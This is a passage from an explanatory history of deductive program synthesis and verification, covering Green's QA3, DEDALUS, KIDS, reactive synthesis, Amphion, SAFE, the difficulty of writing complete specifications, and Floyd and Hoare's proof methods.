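3. Either the object is not at *b* in state *s*, or the answer is to push it from *b* to *c* and then from *c* to *d*.
4. The object is at *b* at the start, so the answer is to push it from *b* to *c* and then from *c* to *d*.

Each step of the proof uses one more fact and adds one more action to the literal. When only the literal is left, it contains a small program for the robot.

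Resolution does not require constructive proofs, however, and Green ran into the same problem as with √2. Suppose that action *i* takes the robot to either *b* or *c*, but it is not known which, and that the robot can then reach *d* by action *j* from *b* or by action *k* from *c*. QA3 could prove that *d* was reachable, but its answer was "*i* then *j*, or *i* then *k*", which gave the robot no way to choose between the two. Green therefore gave the prover axioms for a conditional instruction and for a test of the robot's position, and had it reject any step that would leave two different answers. The solution then became "do *i*; if at *b*, do *j*, otherwise do *k*".

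The same machinery could in principle write ordinary programs. Green used LISP, which is well suited to lists, and showed that one definition of a relation *R* could serve four purposes. If *R*(*x*, *y*) means that *y* is a sorted version of *x*, the prover can check a proposed answer by proving *R* for two particular lists, and it can sort a particular list by proving that a suitable *y* exists. It can verify a program *g* by proving *R*(*x*, *g*(*x*)) for every *x*, and it can write a program by proving that a suitable *y* exists for every *x*. Verification and synthesis are therefore closely related, but in synthesis the prover has to find *g* itself.

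QA3 wrote only simple programs. One puts two different numbers in order, swapping them if necessary, which is about as hard as finding the larger of the two. Sorting a whole list needs induction, and QA3 could not work out the right induction itself. Green divided the task into inserting one number into a sorted list and sorting the list as a whole. For the sorting part, he also supplied the program's name, its number of inputs and the induction hypothesis. Even so, QA3 did not find the program in a reasonable time, although Green found a suitable proof by hand. According to a footnote, QA3 succeeded after he restated the problem with different axioms. The resulting program is insertion sort, except that QA3 took the inserting function as given.

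At the same conference, Waldinger and Lee (1969) presented *PROW*, a system that kept the proof and the program further apart. A theorem prover worked only with axioms about the problem, and a separate component translated the finished proof into LISP. With a different translator, PROW could write in another language. Waldinger and Lee wrote that its programs were free from logical errors and did "not have to be debugged", which is true only if the specification, the axioms and the translator are all correct. *An Improved Program-Synthesizing Algorithm and Its Correctness* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 1974) made the original translator unnecessary by adapting Green's way of tracking answers so that the program was ready as soon as the proof was. It also proved the improved algorithm correct.

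Neither Green's system nor PROW handled loops well. Manna and Waldinger (1977), in *Synthesis*, recalled that the resolution systems could produce programs with conditionals, but their ability to form loops was "rudimentary" because induction fitted awkwardly into resolution. An undated SRI proposal, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, described the early systems as unimpressive beside a human programmer and their results as "understandably meager". It still said that computers would, seemingly inevitably, take over the design of algorithms eventually, but it did not suggest when.

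### Rewriting the specification

In the mid-1970s Manna and Waldinger tried to do without general theorem proving. *Knowledge and Reasoning In Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1975) described what a "projected" system should be able to do. Two years later they had a working one, DEDALUS. It repeatedly replaced parts of the specification with equivalent expressions until the result could run in a simple LISP-like language. It had over a hundred rules for doing this. Many were facts about numbers, lists and sets, such as that every integer divides zero, while a few were general principles of programming.

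One program that DEDALUS constructed tests whether a number *x* is smaller than every number in a list. DEDALUS had a rule that any property holds for all members of an empty list. To apply it, DEDALUS tried to prove that the list was empty. It could neither prove nor disprove this, because the list was an input and might or might not be empty. It therefore split the problem into two cases, which became the branches of an if-then-else. For an empty list, the answer is "true". For any other list, *x* must be smaller than the first number and smaller than everything in the rest. The second requirement is the original problem with a shorter list, so DEDALUS had the program call itself. It first checked that the rest of the list is a permitted input and that the calls must end.

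Proving that a program stops can be harder than this. One way to find the greatest common divisor of *x* and *y* is to swap them if *y* is smaller than *x*, otherwise subtract *x* from *y*, and repeat until *x* is zero. The answer is then *y*. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (12, 6), (6, 12), (6, 6), (6, 0) and (0, 6), so the answer is 6. The swaps sometimes make *y* larger, so the proof can't rely on *y* shrinking at every step. Manna and Waldinger instead compare pairs the way a dictionary orders words, by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. A swap lowers the first number, and a subtraction keeps the first and lowers the second. No sequence of pairs of non-negative integers can go down forever in this order, so the program must stop.

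The extracted program depended heavily on what people supplied. When Manna and Waldinger added three rules about halving even numbers, the derivation could lead to a different algorithm for the greatest common divisor, one that runs fast on binary computers. They pointed out that the technique did not guarantee an efficient program.

Manna and Waldinger's sample of the programs DEDALUS had built includes three for the greatest common divisor and one for the remainder in division. Others find the largest element of a list, test whether a list is in order, or perform basic set operations such as union and intersection. The sample has no sorting program, and every program in it is only a few lines long. Some techniques in the same report, including one for making a problem more general so that it is easier to solve, were not yet part of the system. Manna and Waldinger described DEDALUS as a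 laboratory tool, and they expected programming to be among the last tasks that computers would do well.

They then went back to theorem proving. DEDALUS had needed special mechanisms for conditionals and recursion, and a separate theorem prover to check that programs would stop. Their 1978 framework, published in a journal in 1980, handled all of this within a single proof. Resolution merged goals into conditionals, induction produced recursive calls, and transformation rules supplied facts about the subject. The system used induction when a goal repeated the original one with different inputs, as happened with *i* − *j* in the division example.

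The framework was more powerful than DEDALUS. A single proof gave both the quotient and the remainder, whereas DEDALUS could produce a program for the remainder but not for the quotient. DEDALUS also could not derive the framework's other full example, a program that finds the last element of a list. But DEDALUS ran on a computer, while Manna and Waldinger wrote of the framework that "no implementation exists". They gave a rule that excluded some pointless steps but otherwise left open how a machine should choose its next step. In the division example, a person can see that *y* = 0 and *y* = *y*₁ + 1 are worth trying. A theorem prover would have many other possible moves at each point, most of them useless, and this was one of the reasons the method did not grow.

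### When the proof is the program

A related line of work removed the extraction step. In the constructive type theories of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, every proof is already a program. A proof of "*A* or *B*" consists of a proof of one of them and a record of which one it is. A proof that every *x* has a *z* satisfying *R*(*x*, *z*) is a function that takes any *x* and returns such a *z*, along with a proof that *R* holds. The argument about √2 would not count as a proof, because it never settles which case is true. The proof assistants Rocq and Lean both descend from this tradition, although mathematicians who use Lean usually also allow non-constructive arguments.

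In the early 1980s, the dream of deductive synthesis drew many people, including Paulson, to type theory. He spent years writing derivations in Martin-Löf's theory and built an implementation of it that later became the proof assistant Isabelle. He recalls that researchers occasionally took the proof of an interesting theorem and ran it as a program, but the code was almost always "all but unusable".

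## Why did deductive synthesis stall at small programs?

In 1992, the year Manna and Waldinger published their mature account of deductive synthesis, Rich and Waters judged that no form of automated deduction could yet prove theorems complex enough to produce programs of realistic size. The search for a proof took too long, the prover lacked facts that nobody had written down, and many of the resulting programs were too slow to use.

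### Too many possible steps

A theorem prover builds a proof one step at a time, and several rules may apply at each step. If there are *b* choices at each step and the proof is *d* steps long, the prover may have to try about *b*^*d* paths. Suppose *b* is 10 and the computer tries a million paths a second. In the worst case, finding a five-step proof takes a tenth of a second, a ten-step proof nearly three hours, and a twenty-step proof about three million years.

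Faster hardware barely helps, since a computer a thousand times as fast searches only three steps further in the same time. Ruling out pointless steps helps more because it reduces *b*. With three choices per step instead of ten, the twenty-step proof takes about an hour. But larger programs generally need longer proofs, and a forty-step proof would still take almost 400,000 years.

A person can shorten the search much more by supplying intermediate goals. If someone breaks the original twenty-step proof into four pieces of five steps each, the prover has at most 4 × 100,000 paths to try, which takes less than half a second. But this person has to know the outline of the proof in advance. Flener and Popelínský, in *On the Use of Inductive Reasoning in Program Synthesis*, observed that deductive methods could derive almost any algorithm in principle, but that users almost needed to know the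 final algorithm to speed up the search significantly. Rich and Waters pointed out that people who want to avoid programming probably want to avoid theorem proving too.

### Finding the right induction

Programs that repeat a step need a proof by induction, and the prover may have to find a different statement to prove. For example, the sum of the first *n* odd numbers seems to always be a perfect square, since the sums begin 1, 4, 9, 16. To prove this by induction, we assume that the sum of the first *k* odd numbers is a perfect square and add the next odd number. But a perfect square plus an odd number need not be a perfect square (9 + 5 is 14), so this assumption is not enough to complete the proof.

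We can instead prove the stronger claim that the sum is exactly *n*². If the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*², adding the next one gives *k*² + 2*k* + 1, which is (*k* + 1)². The stronger claim is easier to prove because it gives us more to assume. However, "*n*²" appears nowhere in the original claim, so someone has to think of it. There are infinitely many statements to try, so *b* is unlimited at this point, rather than ten or three. Green's QA3 had the same weakness, so he gave it the induction hypothesis for sorting himself.

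Loops need a similar statement, called a loop invariant, that holds before and after each pass. A program can divide *i* by *j* by starting with a count *y* of 0 and a remainder *r* equal to *i*, then repeatedly subtracting *j* from *r* and adding 1 to *y* until *r* is less than *j*. The invariant is that *i* = *y* · *j* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0. For 17 and 5, the pairs (*y*, *r*) are (0, 17), (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2), which all satisfy it. This invariant is easy to find because it is the specification with one condition removed. But a program that keeps extra records to save time needs invariants about those records, which don't appear in the specification.

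### Facts about every subject

A theorem prover can use only the facts that someone has given it. Smith (1990), in *KIDS*, shows how many facts even a puzzle can require. The puzzle is to place *k* queens on a *k*-by-*k* chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Before he could write the specification, Smith had to define a diagonal (squares on the same upward diagonal have the same row number minus column number). He also had to supply laws for reasoning about these definitions. One law is that adding a number to the end of a list with no repeats creates a repeat exactly when the number is already in the list. A person would find this too obvious to mention, but KIDS needed it to work out when it could add another queen.

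Smith called these definitions and laws a domain theory. The system needed them in addition to a general library of more than 500 rules, and Smith still listed missing rules among the main problems for users. Chess queens are also unusually easy to define precisely. For a payroll program, someone would have to write axioms about tax bands, calendars and sick leave, and few of them would help with a program that controls a lift.

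### Correct but slow

Theorem proving has no bias towards efficient programs, as Rich and Waters noted, so even when the prover finds a proof, the resulting program may be as impractical as division by repeated subtraction. The first queens program that KIDS derived took about an hour to find all 92 solutions for eight queens, while the final version took less than a second.

The difference came from a series of optimisations. The first program did work proportional to *k*² for every partial arrangement of queens. The final one kept running records of the free rows and occupied diagonals, which made the work per arrangement constant. Each record came with an invariant linking it to the queens already on the board, so KIDS didn't have to search for one.

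But a person had to choose each optimisation and point to the part of the program it should change. The whole derivation took about 15 minutes, not counting the time spent on the domain theory, and required 16 high-level decisions, which set off hundreds of smaller steps. Smith designed the work as a sequence of short deductions to keep the search small, just as breaking a twenty-step proof into four pieces does.

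### Programs that never finish

The programs discussed so far take an input, return an answer and stop. Others, such as a lift controller, have to keep reacting to their surroundings indefinitely. Researchers mostly used games and automata (simple abstract machines) instead of theorem provers to study the synthesis of these reactive systems, and they proved how hard this synthesis is.

In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church asked whether an algorithm could take a logical specification and construct a circuit that satisfies it for every possible stream of inputs. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. It must never grant both clients access at once, and it must eventually answer every request. We can treat this as a game in which the environment chooses the requests and tries to force an error, while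 the circuit chooses the grants. A strategy that always wins for the circuit is a correct design. One such strategy is to ignore the requests and alternate grants between the two clients forever.

In 1969 Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem by showing that an algorithm can always determine which side wins and construct a winning strategy. But the computation required could grow faster than any fixed stack of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). In 1974 Larry Stockmeyer wrote of a central step in the solution that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed".

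Amir Pnueli then introduced temporal logic for specifying reactive systems. It has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next moment", and it greatly reduced the computation synthesis required, though the amount was still very large. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner published a method for constructing a system that would satisfy a temporal specification whatever its environment did. Earlier methods had looked only for some sequence of events that satisfied the specification, which does not show that any system can guarantee it. For example, a specification might require an arbiter to give a grant exactly when a request will arrive one moment later. Many sequences of events satisfy this requirement, but an arbiter that could guarantee it would need what Pnueli called clairvoyance in *Synthesis of Designs* (2006).

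The running time of the 1989 method is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2^*n*) for a specification of length *n*. One exponential comes from translating the specification into a nondeterministic automaton, which reads a sequence of events and can have several possible next states after each one. This automaton can have about 2^*n* states. The other exponential comes from converting it into a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible next state after each event. The deterministic automaton has to track which combination of states the original could be in, and *M* states have 2^*M* combinations.

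| *n* | 2^*n* | 2^(2^*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 18 billion billion |

Rosner also showed that the problem itself requires this much computation in the worst case, so no algorithm can avoid it on every specification. For systems made of several processes that receive different inputs, Pnueli and Rosner found that no algorithm can solve the problem in general, even with only two independent processes.

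The specifications that engineers actually write may be easier than the worst case. But *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that the worst-case result gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it. The paper uses a restricted form of specification called GR(1), which requires that if certain things keep happening in the system's surroundings, certain things keep happening in the system too. For an arbiter, a GR(1) specification might require that no client waits forever if the shared connection keeps becoming free.

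Synthesis from a GR(1) specification with *m* assumptions, *n* guarantees and *N* possible states takes a number of steps proportional to *m* · *n* · *N*². This is far better than a double exponential, but *N* can double with every on/off signal added to the design.

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on an arbiter for an industrial standard that lets up to 16 devices compete for a connection inside a chip. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The synthesized circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times as large as one designed by hand, whose size hardly depended on the number of devices. The synthesized circuit was correct by construction, but a chip maker would have had good reason to prefer the manual design.

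Another approach, bounded synthesis, looks only for small solutions. Finkbeiner reports that by 2014 the field had held its first competition, with roughly 500 benchmark problems, and that researchers had synthesised device drivers, including one for an Intel network controller. Several decades after Church asked his question, reactive synthesis had become useful for some small components.

### Schedulers and spacecraft

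Deductive synthesis had its best results where a small group of experts could describe one subject thoroughly. By 1996 researchers had used KIDS to derive over 70 algorithms, and Smith and Green were applying it to military transport (*Toward Practical Applications of Software Synthesis*, 1996). One resulting program, KTS, planned about 10,000 movements of people and cargo in one to three minutes. Of two schedulers that the US military used or had used, one reportedly took several hours for a problem of this size and the other about 36 hours.

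That comparison is rough. Smith and Green had no direct access to the other schedulers and relied on reports of their speed. The slowest one ran on a mainframe, and another military scheduler of about the same speed took more constraints into account than KTS did. Still, these differences alone can hardly explain such a large gap, which shows that synthesised programs could be very fast.

The Air Force also used a related scheduler called ITAS, which ran on a laptop and planned flights for a fleet of 26 transport aircraft in the Pacific. After a hurricane struck Hawaii in 1992, staff needed hours and two sheets of legal paper to plan the relief flights. ITAS could schedule the same flights in a few seconds. In September 1995, it was the only scheduler used in an international exercise. Developing ITAS to that point took many rounds in which researchers talked to the Air Force planners, extended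 the domain theory, generated a new scheduler and watched people use it.

NASA's Amphion needed much less guidance from its users. A planetary scientist drew a diagram of a geometric problem, such as finding the angle of sunlight at the point on Jupiter closest to the Galileo spacecraft. A theorem prover from SRI then assembled a Fortran program from an existing library of subroutines. *AMPHION*, by Lowry, Philpot, Waldinger and colleagues, reports that the Jupiter program took 52 seconds to generate, and that only four of more than a hundred programs took longer than three minutes. Users could write specifications after a short tutorial.

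Amphion avoided most of the obstacles. Its designers controlled the search with special tactics for combining subroutines, as Lowry and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Domain-Oriented Software Design Environments*. The Jupiter program is a sequence of subroutine calls with no loops, so it required no induction. The subroutines were already efficient. The remaining obstacle was writing the axioms, and experts in the subject and in formal methods spent three months on the first version.

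Flener and Popelínský regarded the synthesis of programs without loops as mere rewriting, so Amphion would probably not have impressed them. This seems too harsh. The scientist's diagram described points, rays and planets, and Amphion worked out how the program should handle coordinate systems, units, and the time light takes to travel. But it did this for one subject, and each new subject needed a new domain theory. NASA researchers later built several, including one for Amphion/NAV, which generated software for estimating the state of a system, such as a vehicle's position.

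### One feature given up

Rich and Waters saw that every approach in the field gave up one feature of the "cocktail party" ideal, and the systems that worked fit this pattern.

The narrow-domain approach gave up generality, as Amphion did. It also produced simpler commercial tools, including some that generated a data-entry program from a picture of the screen, without proving anything. The bottom-up approach gave up end users and offered programmers more powerful languages. In SETL, one such language, a programmer could write "for all *x* in *S*" and let the compiler choose how to store the set *S*. The compiler was only moderately successful at producing efficient code, so programmers could tell it how to store particular sets, but they often found it hard to pick a method.

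The assistant approach gave up full automation. Rich and Waters observed that deductive systems typically took this approach because they needed advice to control the search. KIDS is an example, though it gave up a second feature too, since its users also had to write formal specifications. Rich and Waters expected future systems to be more like vacuum cleaners than self-cleaning ovens, making people much more productive but leaving them with plenty of work.

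### Was it only a lack of money?

Deductive synthesis may have been easier than all this suggests, and stalled because it ran out of money or went out of fashion. Budget cuts did hurt the Air Force's programme, and in 1996 Smith and Green wrote that formal methods needed dramatic successes to attract industry, government and even American academics. Fashion probably also slowed work on reactive systems, where a worst-case result put people off for years. But the practical methods that eventually appeared built on large advances in verification tools during the 1980s and 1990s, so they might not have been possible much sooner.

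The history of KIDS suggests otherwise, because a capable team with long-running support moved towards a narrower goal. The Navy and the Air Force paid for KIDS in the 1980s, and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, supported it in the 1990s. Kestrel Institute's *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project* lists it as active from 1987 to 2001. In 1990 Smith believed that KIDS could become economical for routine programming, and he planned to use it to develop KIDS itself. He also admitted that it was still far from having enough general knowledge for this. By 1996 he and Green were concentrating on schedulers.

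Researchers who did without proofs had trouble with large programs too. *Synthesis of Large Programs from Specific Dialogues* (Lenat, 1975) describes PUP6, a system that wrote programs by questioning the user and drawing on stored knowledge about programming. It produced three programs, one of which learned to recognise structures such as arches from examples. But users had to phrase their answers much as in the conversation on which Lenat had modelled the system. Lenat concluded that many assumptions that are reasonable for tiny programs become limiting in large ones. The difficulty of scaling up a method without proofs suggests that deductive synthesis stalled not only because it was unfashionable.

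More funding would certainly have produced more domain theories, and probably more systems like Amphion. It would have done little to improve the proof search, because extra computing power barely lengthens the proofs a machine can find. Finding longer proofs required a better way to choose which step to try next, and AI systems learned one from examples decades later.

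## Why was it so hard to say what a program should do?

Even a theorem prover that always found a proof would need a specification to start from. Sorting and division can be specified in a line or two because mathematicians have long agreed on what those words mean, but most software has no such definition. At a NATO conference on software in 1968, E. E. David of Bell Laboratories complained that in many cases nobody could specify "in a logically tight way" what a program was supposed to do (Shapiro, *Splitting the Difference*, 1997).

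It is hard to say completely what even a tiny program should do. Rich and Waters describe a function that reads a number in octal, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. If a string of characters contains an octal number, possibly with blanks around it, the function returns the number's value. Otherwise it returns −1. This description leaves open whether the number may have a minus sign. If it may, an answer of −1 could mean that the string contained −1 or that it contained no number at all. The description also leaves open what should happen when the number is too big for the computer to store. Whoever writes the program has to settle both questions, and may do so without noticing.

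### From English to a specification

Robert Balzer had hoped in 1973 that users would describe their tasks in ordinary language, and he spent the following years working on such gaps. Balzer, Goldman and Wile (1977) argued in *Informality in Program Specifications* that people always begin with an informal idea of what they want and then translate it into a formal language, usually by hand and with many clerical errors. They studied real specifications in English and found that the writers constantly left things out and relied on the reader to supply them from context. They built a prototype, SAFE, to supply the missing information in the same way.

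Their first example was a system that distributes incoming messages to offices according to keywords in the text. One rule was to replace all line feeds (the characters that end a line) with spaces. SAFE had to infer that this meant the line feeds in the text of the current message, and that the plural called for a loop. Another rule sent each message to every "assigned" office, although offices could be assigned to either messages or keywords. SAFE resolved this using an earlier sentence, which implied that offices were assigned to a message in order to distribute it.

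SAFE listed the possible readings of each incomplete phrase, most likely first, and tried them in turn. *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, explains how SAFE tested these readings. It simulated the resulting program with symbols in place of real data, running each loop only once. It rejected any combination of readings that broke general rules for sensible programs, such as the rule that a program must produce something before using it. If the context did not show which reading was right, SAFE asked the user.

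The message example required about 61 decisions, including 18 about missing operands (the things an action applies to) and 22 about incomplete references. SAFE got all but one right. The description called for editing each message, which removed the punctuation, before the keyword search. SAFE's one error was sending the offices the edited message instead of the original, because it had no way to represent what an object had been like before a change.

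That one mistake matters more than the score. The faulty specification broke none of SAFE's rules, so a theorem prover could have derived a program from it and proved the program correct. Recognizing the mistake required knowing that office workers want punctuation in their messages.

The second example came from a system for sharing a satellite channel. SAFE checked whether the program would fill in every part of its output and found that nothing calculated how long each transmission should last. Balzer and colleagues had taken the example from a real specification, which had the same omission. So a machine could catch some omissions, as long as they left a detectable gap in the program.

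SAFE made 60 of 61 decisions correctly after its team had marked the grammar of each sentence with brackets and, for the satellite example, separately supplied the formulas and a description of the objects. New examples kept exposing new problems, which the team solved by extending SAFE, so the score is not an estimate of how it would have done on a new description. A later system, WATSON, started from examples of a control system's typical operation instead of general descriptions. It generalised these into rules and then repaired the inconsistencies and gaps (*Inferring Formal Software Specifications from Episodic Descriptions*, 1987), but any such repair is another guess about what somebody wanted.

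Balzer's group also designed a formal language, Gist, whose constructs imitated English. A Gist specification could express "send this message by any route which will deliver it" without describing how to find the route. Feather (1984) reports in *Specification and Transformation* that Gist specifications were still hard to understand, like those in every other formal language. So Bill Swartout, a member of the group, wrote a program that paraphrased Gist specifications in English, and even experienced Gist users found that it helped them locate mistakes. Feather thought that better languages could narrow but never close the gap between what people intend and what they write down formally.

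Balzer concluded in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1985) that, besides turning specifications into programs, automatic programming had to acquire the specification and determine that it was the intended one. A theorem prover can do neither of these, because a proof relates a program to a specification, and what people intend is not yet in a form that a proof can refer to.

### Knowledge of oil wells

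David Barstow worked at the research laboratory of Schlumberger, a company that measures oil wells. Its engineers lowered instruments into a borehole, and its programs used the readings to estimate things that nobody could measure directly, such as how much of the pore space in the rock contained water. The rest had to contain oil or gas. Barstow (1984), in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, gives the standard formula. With its three adjustable parameters set to simple values, it is:

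*S*² = *W* / (*p*² · *R*)

Here *S* is the share of the pore space that contains water, *p* is the share of the rock that is pore space, and *W* and *R* are the electrical resistivities of the water and of the whole formation. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *W* is 0.1 and *R* is 10. Then *S*² is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, so *S* is 0.5 and half the pore space may hold oil or gas. If *R* is 2 instead, *S*² is 1.25 and *S* is about 1.12, which is impossible because water can't fill more than 100% of the pore space.

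The program has to handle this impossible result sensibly, and the right response depends on which assumption about the rock was wrong. Barstow's group examined several of the company's programs, which ran from 50 to 200 pages of Fortran. In a typical one, about a quarter of the calculation code dealt with the central formulas, and the rest handled special situations, such as a saturation above 100%.

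Barstow also worked through how an expert would write one such program. The task was to estimate what a rock was made of from four measurements, and it came with seven equations in seven unknowns. A computer could solve these equations, but analysts knew that two of them, for gamma rays and resistivity, were only rough approximations. Without those two, the part of the problem that concerned the solid rock had only four equations for five unknowns. Silt is essentially ground-up quartz, so the two remaining instruments could not distinguish it from the quartz in the rest of the rock. The analysts therefore treated the two as one material, which left four equations in four unknowns, and a later step could separate them.

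Deduction alone would not have called for any of this. A deductive system could have derived a program from the original seven equations and proved that the program solved them, but the estimates would have been worse. Barstow concluded that knowledge of the task domain was at least as important as deduction, and that any automatic programming system for ordinary users would have to be specific to one domain. Domain knowledge also kept changing as people ran new experiments and developed new theories, so nobody could write it down once and for all.

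This evidence comes from one company in one field, and Barstow thought it only "probably" held for many other fields. Algorithms mattered more in military scheduling, for example, although the schedulers also depended on long work with subject experts. Rich and Waters made a similar point about a manager who asks for a new accounting system. The request can be brief only because it is vague. An accounting expert, a systems analyst and a programmer then add detail in turn, and someone who knows nothing about programming never has to explain the job to someone who knows nothing about accounting.

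### The cash machine

Rich and Waters's best example is a description of a cash machine. To withdraw money, a customer inserts a card, enters a password, specifies an account and selects an amount, and the machine dispenses the cash. Rich and Waters found several kinds of omission in this description, though it will seem nearly complete to readers who have used a cash machine. For each kind, it is easy to think of a terrible program that fits the description.

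| Left out | Question for the bank | A program that still fits the description |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | What does each screen show? | It shows each instruction for a tenth of a second |
| Timing | How fast must the machine respond? | It dispenses the cash an hour later |
| Errors | What if the line to the bank's computer fails? | It dispenses the cash and never records the withdrawal |
| Fraud | How does the bank protect the stored passwords? | It keeps them where any employee can read them |

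Adding a missing requirement often creates the need for another. Suppose the bank adds that the machine must charge the customer's account. If the machine charges the account first and the banknotes then jam, the customer pays for money that never comes out. If it dispenses the notes first and the line then fails, the bank gives the money away. The bank could require the machine to send a message cancelling the charge after a jam, but that message might get lost. Rich and Waters pointed out that a complete requirement would have to list every possible error in the customer's input, the machine, the central computer and the lines between them, along with the correct response to each.

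Some requirements are hard to write down. A bank, for example, may want a program to be as efficient as possible and easy to modify, but also cheap and ready soon. It could set a fixed limit for each, but it wants a sensible compromise among them, and it can't tell what is sensible until it knows how much improving one would worsen the others.

People who believed in complete requirements often compared them to legal contracts. Rich and Waters replied that contracts aren't complete either. A contract works when both sides make a good-faith effort towards a common end. A party acting in bad faith can always cheat while following the exact wording, and there is "no practical limit" to how much one would have to write to prevent it.

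To produce an efficient program, a program generator is supposed to use every freedom that the specification allows, so its search can have the same effect as cheating. For example, a careless specification of sorting permits a program that always returns an empty list. That program is shorter and faster than any real sorting program, so a search for efficient programs would tend to favour it. A human programmer would never consider it, because they know why people sort lists.

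Rich and Waters therefore wanted automatic systems to make reasonable assumptions about what the user had left out, and to explain those assumptions so the user could correct them. Making such assumptions requires the domain knowledge that Barstow had called for. It also limits what a proof can guarantee, because nobody can prove that a program satisfies the spirit of a request. The proof doesn't cover an assumption until somebody writes it into the specification.

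Their claim that requirements can never be complete is too strong for some programs. The two-part specification of sorting determines the output for every list of numbers, so it is complete if speed doesn't matter. The claim is much more convincing for a cash machine, which has to deal with customers, thieves and broken telephone lines.

### Specifications that change along the way

In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued that people can't count on finishing a specification before starting on the program, however long they spend on it. First, the available technology may force a change to the specification. If a program keeps its list of waiting jobs in a fixed block of memory, the list has a maximum length, so the specification needs a rule for when it is full. Second, programmers may discover something better during implementation.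 A programmer adding a search command to a text editor may find an existing routine that also handles wildcards, and the users may want that too.

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks went further. He thought that clients, even with an engineer's help, could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly before they had built and tried some versions of it. He believed much of the real work was "the debugging of the specification", and he proposed building quick, crude prototypes and letting clients react to them.

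Balzer and colleagues proposed a partial answer in 1977. They wanted specifications that a computer could run, however slowly, so that users could try the behaviour before anyone wrote the efficient version. This would reveal many misunderstandings, but not those about speed or cost, which depend on the implementation. Someone or something also has to revise the program and its proof after every change to the specification. The Air Force's 1983 plan relied on automated replay for this, but its experiment never tested replay.

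### Short specifications that are still useful

All these difficulties concern complete specifications, but a partial one can still be worth proving. "Never crashes" is the standard example. It is short because the programming language already determines what counts as a crash, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. The same definition works for a payroll program and a lift controller, so writing the specification requires no knowledge of accounting or lifts. ("Never harms anyone" is just as short, but no programming language defines harm.) The bug that de Gouw and de Boer found in Java's sorting routine was a crash, and finding it was clearly useful.

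Other short specifications concern a particular program but cover only the part that matters most. A bank might want a proof that its cash machine never dispenses more than the customer requested, whatever the screens look like. *General Message Flow Modulator* describes a family of security programs that filter and transform messages. Its proof shows that, for any choice of filters and transforms, the program applies the appropriate ones to every incoming message. If a transform encrypts messages, someone has to verify the encryption separately, but the proof already rules out a message that skips it. Despite his doubts, Brooks expected verification to be very important for secure operating-system kernels.

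Partial specifications help much more with verification than with automatic programming. A bank might specify only that a cash machine must never crash and never dispense too much. Engineers who set out to build a working cash machine will produce one that already does roughly what it should, so the bank learns something new from a proof that it has these two properties. A synthesis system given only the same two properties could return a machine that does nothing, which satisfies both, along with a valid but vacuous proof. The same problem returned when language models began to write proofs.

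## Did forecasts about proving programs correct fare better?

Forecasts about program verification fared somewhat better than those about automatic programming. Verification requires less of a machine, because people write the program and can choose to prove only the properties that matter most. Researchers eventually verified a few real systems in full, which prominent critics had called impossible. But this took almost fifty years from the first proposal, and proof did not replace testing, although that was the original expectation.

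### From debugging to proof

Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct in the 1940s. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed that proofs should replace debugging. McCarthy (1981) dates his first proposal to 1960. In *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, a paper for a 1962 congress, he wrote that it should be possible "almost to eliminate debugging". He defined debugging as trying a program on cases one hopes are typical until it seems to work. Programmers would instead prove that the program meets its specification, and a computer would check the proof. McCarthy gave no date for this change, but he thought such proofs could become easy to write, because a computer can do more work to check each step than a person is willing to do, so the steps can be bigger.

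In 1967 Robert Floyd published a general method for proving properties of programs that carry out one instruction after another. It attaches statements, called assertions, to points in the program's flowchart. The proof shows that if the assertion at one point is true, the one at the next point will be true when the program gets there.

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare adapted Floyd's method to the text of programs. His *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gives a rule for assignments, the instructions that store a value in a variable. A statement about *x* is true after the program stores *f* in *x* if the same statement, with *x* replaced by *f*, was true beforehand.

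The loop described earlier for dividing *i* by *j* begins with two assignments:

*r* := *i*
*y* := 0

The rest of the program relies on the invariant *i* = *y* · *j* + *r*, so we need to show that these two lines make it true. We work backwards. The second line stores 0 in *y*, so the invariant is true afterwards if *i* = 0 · *j* + *r* was true before. The first line stores *i* in *r*, so that equation is true if *i* = 0 · *j* + *i* was true at the start. This holds for any numbers, so the two lines always make the invariant true. The argument uses only substitution and simple algebra, which a machine can do.

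Hoare had further rules for joining the proofs of consecutive instructions and for carrying an invariant through a loop. The division program has only four assignments and one loop, but his full proof took twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". The rules couldn't be used to prove that a program finishes, so the theorem is true even when *j* is 0 and this program runs forever.

Hoare's forecast was more cautious than McCarthy's. He wrote that the advantages of proving programs would "eventually outweigh the difficulties", but that the practice would not spread until proof techniques became considerably more powerful. In *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009), he recalled expecting no widespread industrial use before he reached retirement age, which was one reason he left industry for a university in 1968. Proofs were still not in widespread industrial use when he retired in 1999. People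 tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were, but Hoare's move to a university is consistent with his having made this one at the time.

Also in 1969, James King, a doctoral student, proposed a "program verifier" in which a person would write the program and its assertions, and the machine would use a theorem prover to prove the assertions. Hoare (2005), in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, calls the early attempts premature. They depended on the same weak theorem provers that held back deductive synthesis. In 1981, two decades after his proposal, McCarthy acknowledged that neither automatic nor interactive verification had come into practical use.

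### The critics

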